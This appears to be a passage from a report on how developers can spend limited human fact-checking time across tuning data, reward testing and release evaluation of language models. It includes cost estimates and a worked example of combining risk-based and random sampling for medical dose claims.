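| Release evaluation | One fiftieth of a 1,000-claim estimate of the error rate | The release decision and the published score | When a new model replaces this one |

People checking tuning data can achieve much more in an hour by sampling a suspect source, as in the earlier example with ten sources, than by correcting examples one at a time. Corrected examples can be reused for later models, but not indefinitely. Niwa and colleagues judged that the answers to about a quarter of their questions could change within a year, and the answers to another fifth over a longer period. Their questions came from social media rumours, so a set of history questions would last longer.

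In preference training, human verdicts have the most influence when the developer uses them to test the program that provides the reward. A test on 300 claims takes 15 hours, and fixing a fault it reveals changes the reward for every later answer. A mistake in the human verdicts can affect just as many rewards.

These verdicts may also go out of date soonest. Amatya and colleagues note that some methods use preference data gathered before training, which may stop resembling the model's answers as the model changes. FactAlign, one of the methods they tested, is designed to collect new answers periodically for this reason. In their comparison, however, methods with fixed data did about as well as methods that scored new answers throughout training, and the design of the reward made more difference. This suggests that developers should make sure the reward is accurate before worrying about how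 fresh the data is.

At release, the verdicts affect the model only if they change what the developer does. If the developer would release it whether the error rate was 3% or 7%, the 50 hours of checking make the published figure more accurate but don't change the model. The developer can also use a random sample to correct an automated grader's results, as an earlier section explained, and to find out what kinds of error remain before choosing the next model's training data.

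For that reason, a developer with few hours to spend should probably start with a random sample of its current model's answers and use the same verdicts for all of these purposes. This is a judgment, because none of the studies described here compared the models that result from spending equal hours at each stage.

### Delay and scarce experts

Human checking takes time as well as money. Ten people who each work 30 hours a week would need more than three weeks to check 20,000 claims. Rushing them would be counterproductive, since checkers make more mistakes as they tire. *MRMR* recommended that annotators do no more than ten questions a day, and the work took three months. A developer can avoid some of the delay by checking tuning data while it is still collecting more, but it has to wait for the finished model before checking that model's answers.

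Hiring more people helps only if they know the subject well, since even specialists do worse on neighbouring topics. Professional fact-checking has also been shrinking. The Reporters' Lab *2026 census* (2026) counted a net loss of 23 fact-checking projects in 2025. However, the closures may leave some experienced checkers looking for other work.

Specialists use their time better when they judge disputes than when they start from scratch. In the study by Huang and colleagues, specialists judged 621 claims in the first round, but only 361, 247 and 182 in the three rounds where they reviewed a program's objections. Those three rounds together took about half as long as the first but produced all of the improvement in accuracy described earlier.

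### Sampling or full review

The argument for having people check every answer is strongest where a single error can injure someone. Developers can estimate how often a model is wrong by checking a sample, but this doesn't correct errors in the unchecked answers, so a model that gives the right dose 99% of the time could still harm a patient.

Full review is practical for text that stays the same. For a set of tuning examples or prepared answers with 500 claims about doses, one medical checker would need 50 hours at six minutes per claim, which would cost $3,000 at $60 an hour. Having two more checkers review the same claims would bring the cost to $9,000. By the rule above, each check has an expected benefit of $80, before counting how many people might read the same answer.

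Human checking isn't practical for answers that a model writes on demand. Jung and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure of 40 million people a day who use ChatGPT for health questions. If each of them received one claim that took a doctor six minutes to check, checking them all would take 4 million hours a day, or 500,000 doctors working eight hours each. Before release, people can review every answer in a test, but users will ask different questions and get answers that nobody has reviewed.

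For those answers, the developer has to rely on what it learns from a test. Combining risk-based and random checking in that test gives the most information for the money. Suppose a program flags 500 of the 20,000 claims as dangerous if false. Medical checkers review all 500, and general checkers review a random 1,000 of the rest. This takes 100 hours and costs $4,250, compared with $25,000 for general checkers to review all 20,000.

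The random part is essential, because the program will fail to flag some dangerous claims. It also allows the developer to calculate the overall error rate correctly. If 50 of the 500 flagged claims are false (10%), and 40 of the random 1,000 (4%), simply pooling them gives 90 errors in 1,500, or 6%. But flagged claims make up only 2.5% of the total, so the correct estimate is

$$0.025\times10\%+0.975\times4\%\approx4.2\%.$$

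Neither plan guarantees safety. If 1% of the 500 prepared dose claims are wrong and one checker catches 80% of the errors, one of the five wrong doses will remain. A second checker might find it, though specialists tend to miss some of the same errors. If even one wrong dose is unacceptable, the developer can have the model quote a reviewed answer word for word or refer the user to a pharmacist.
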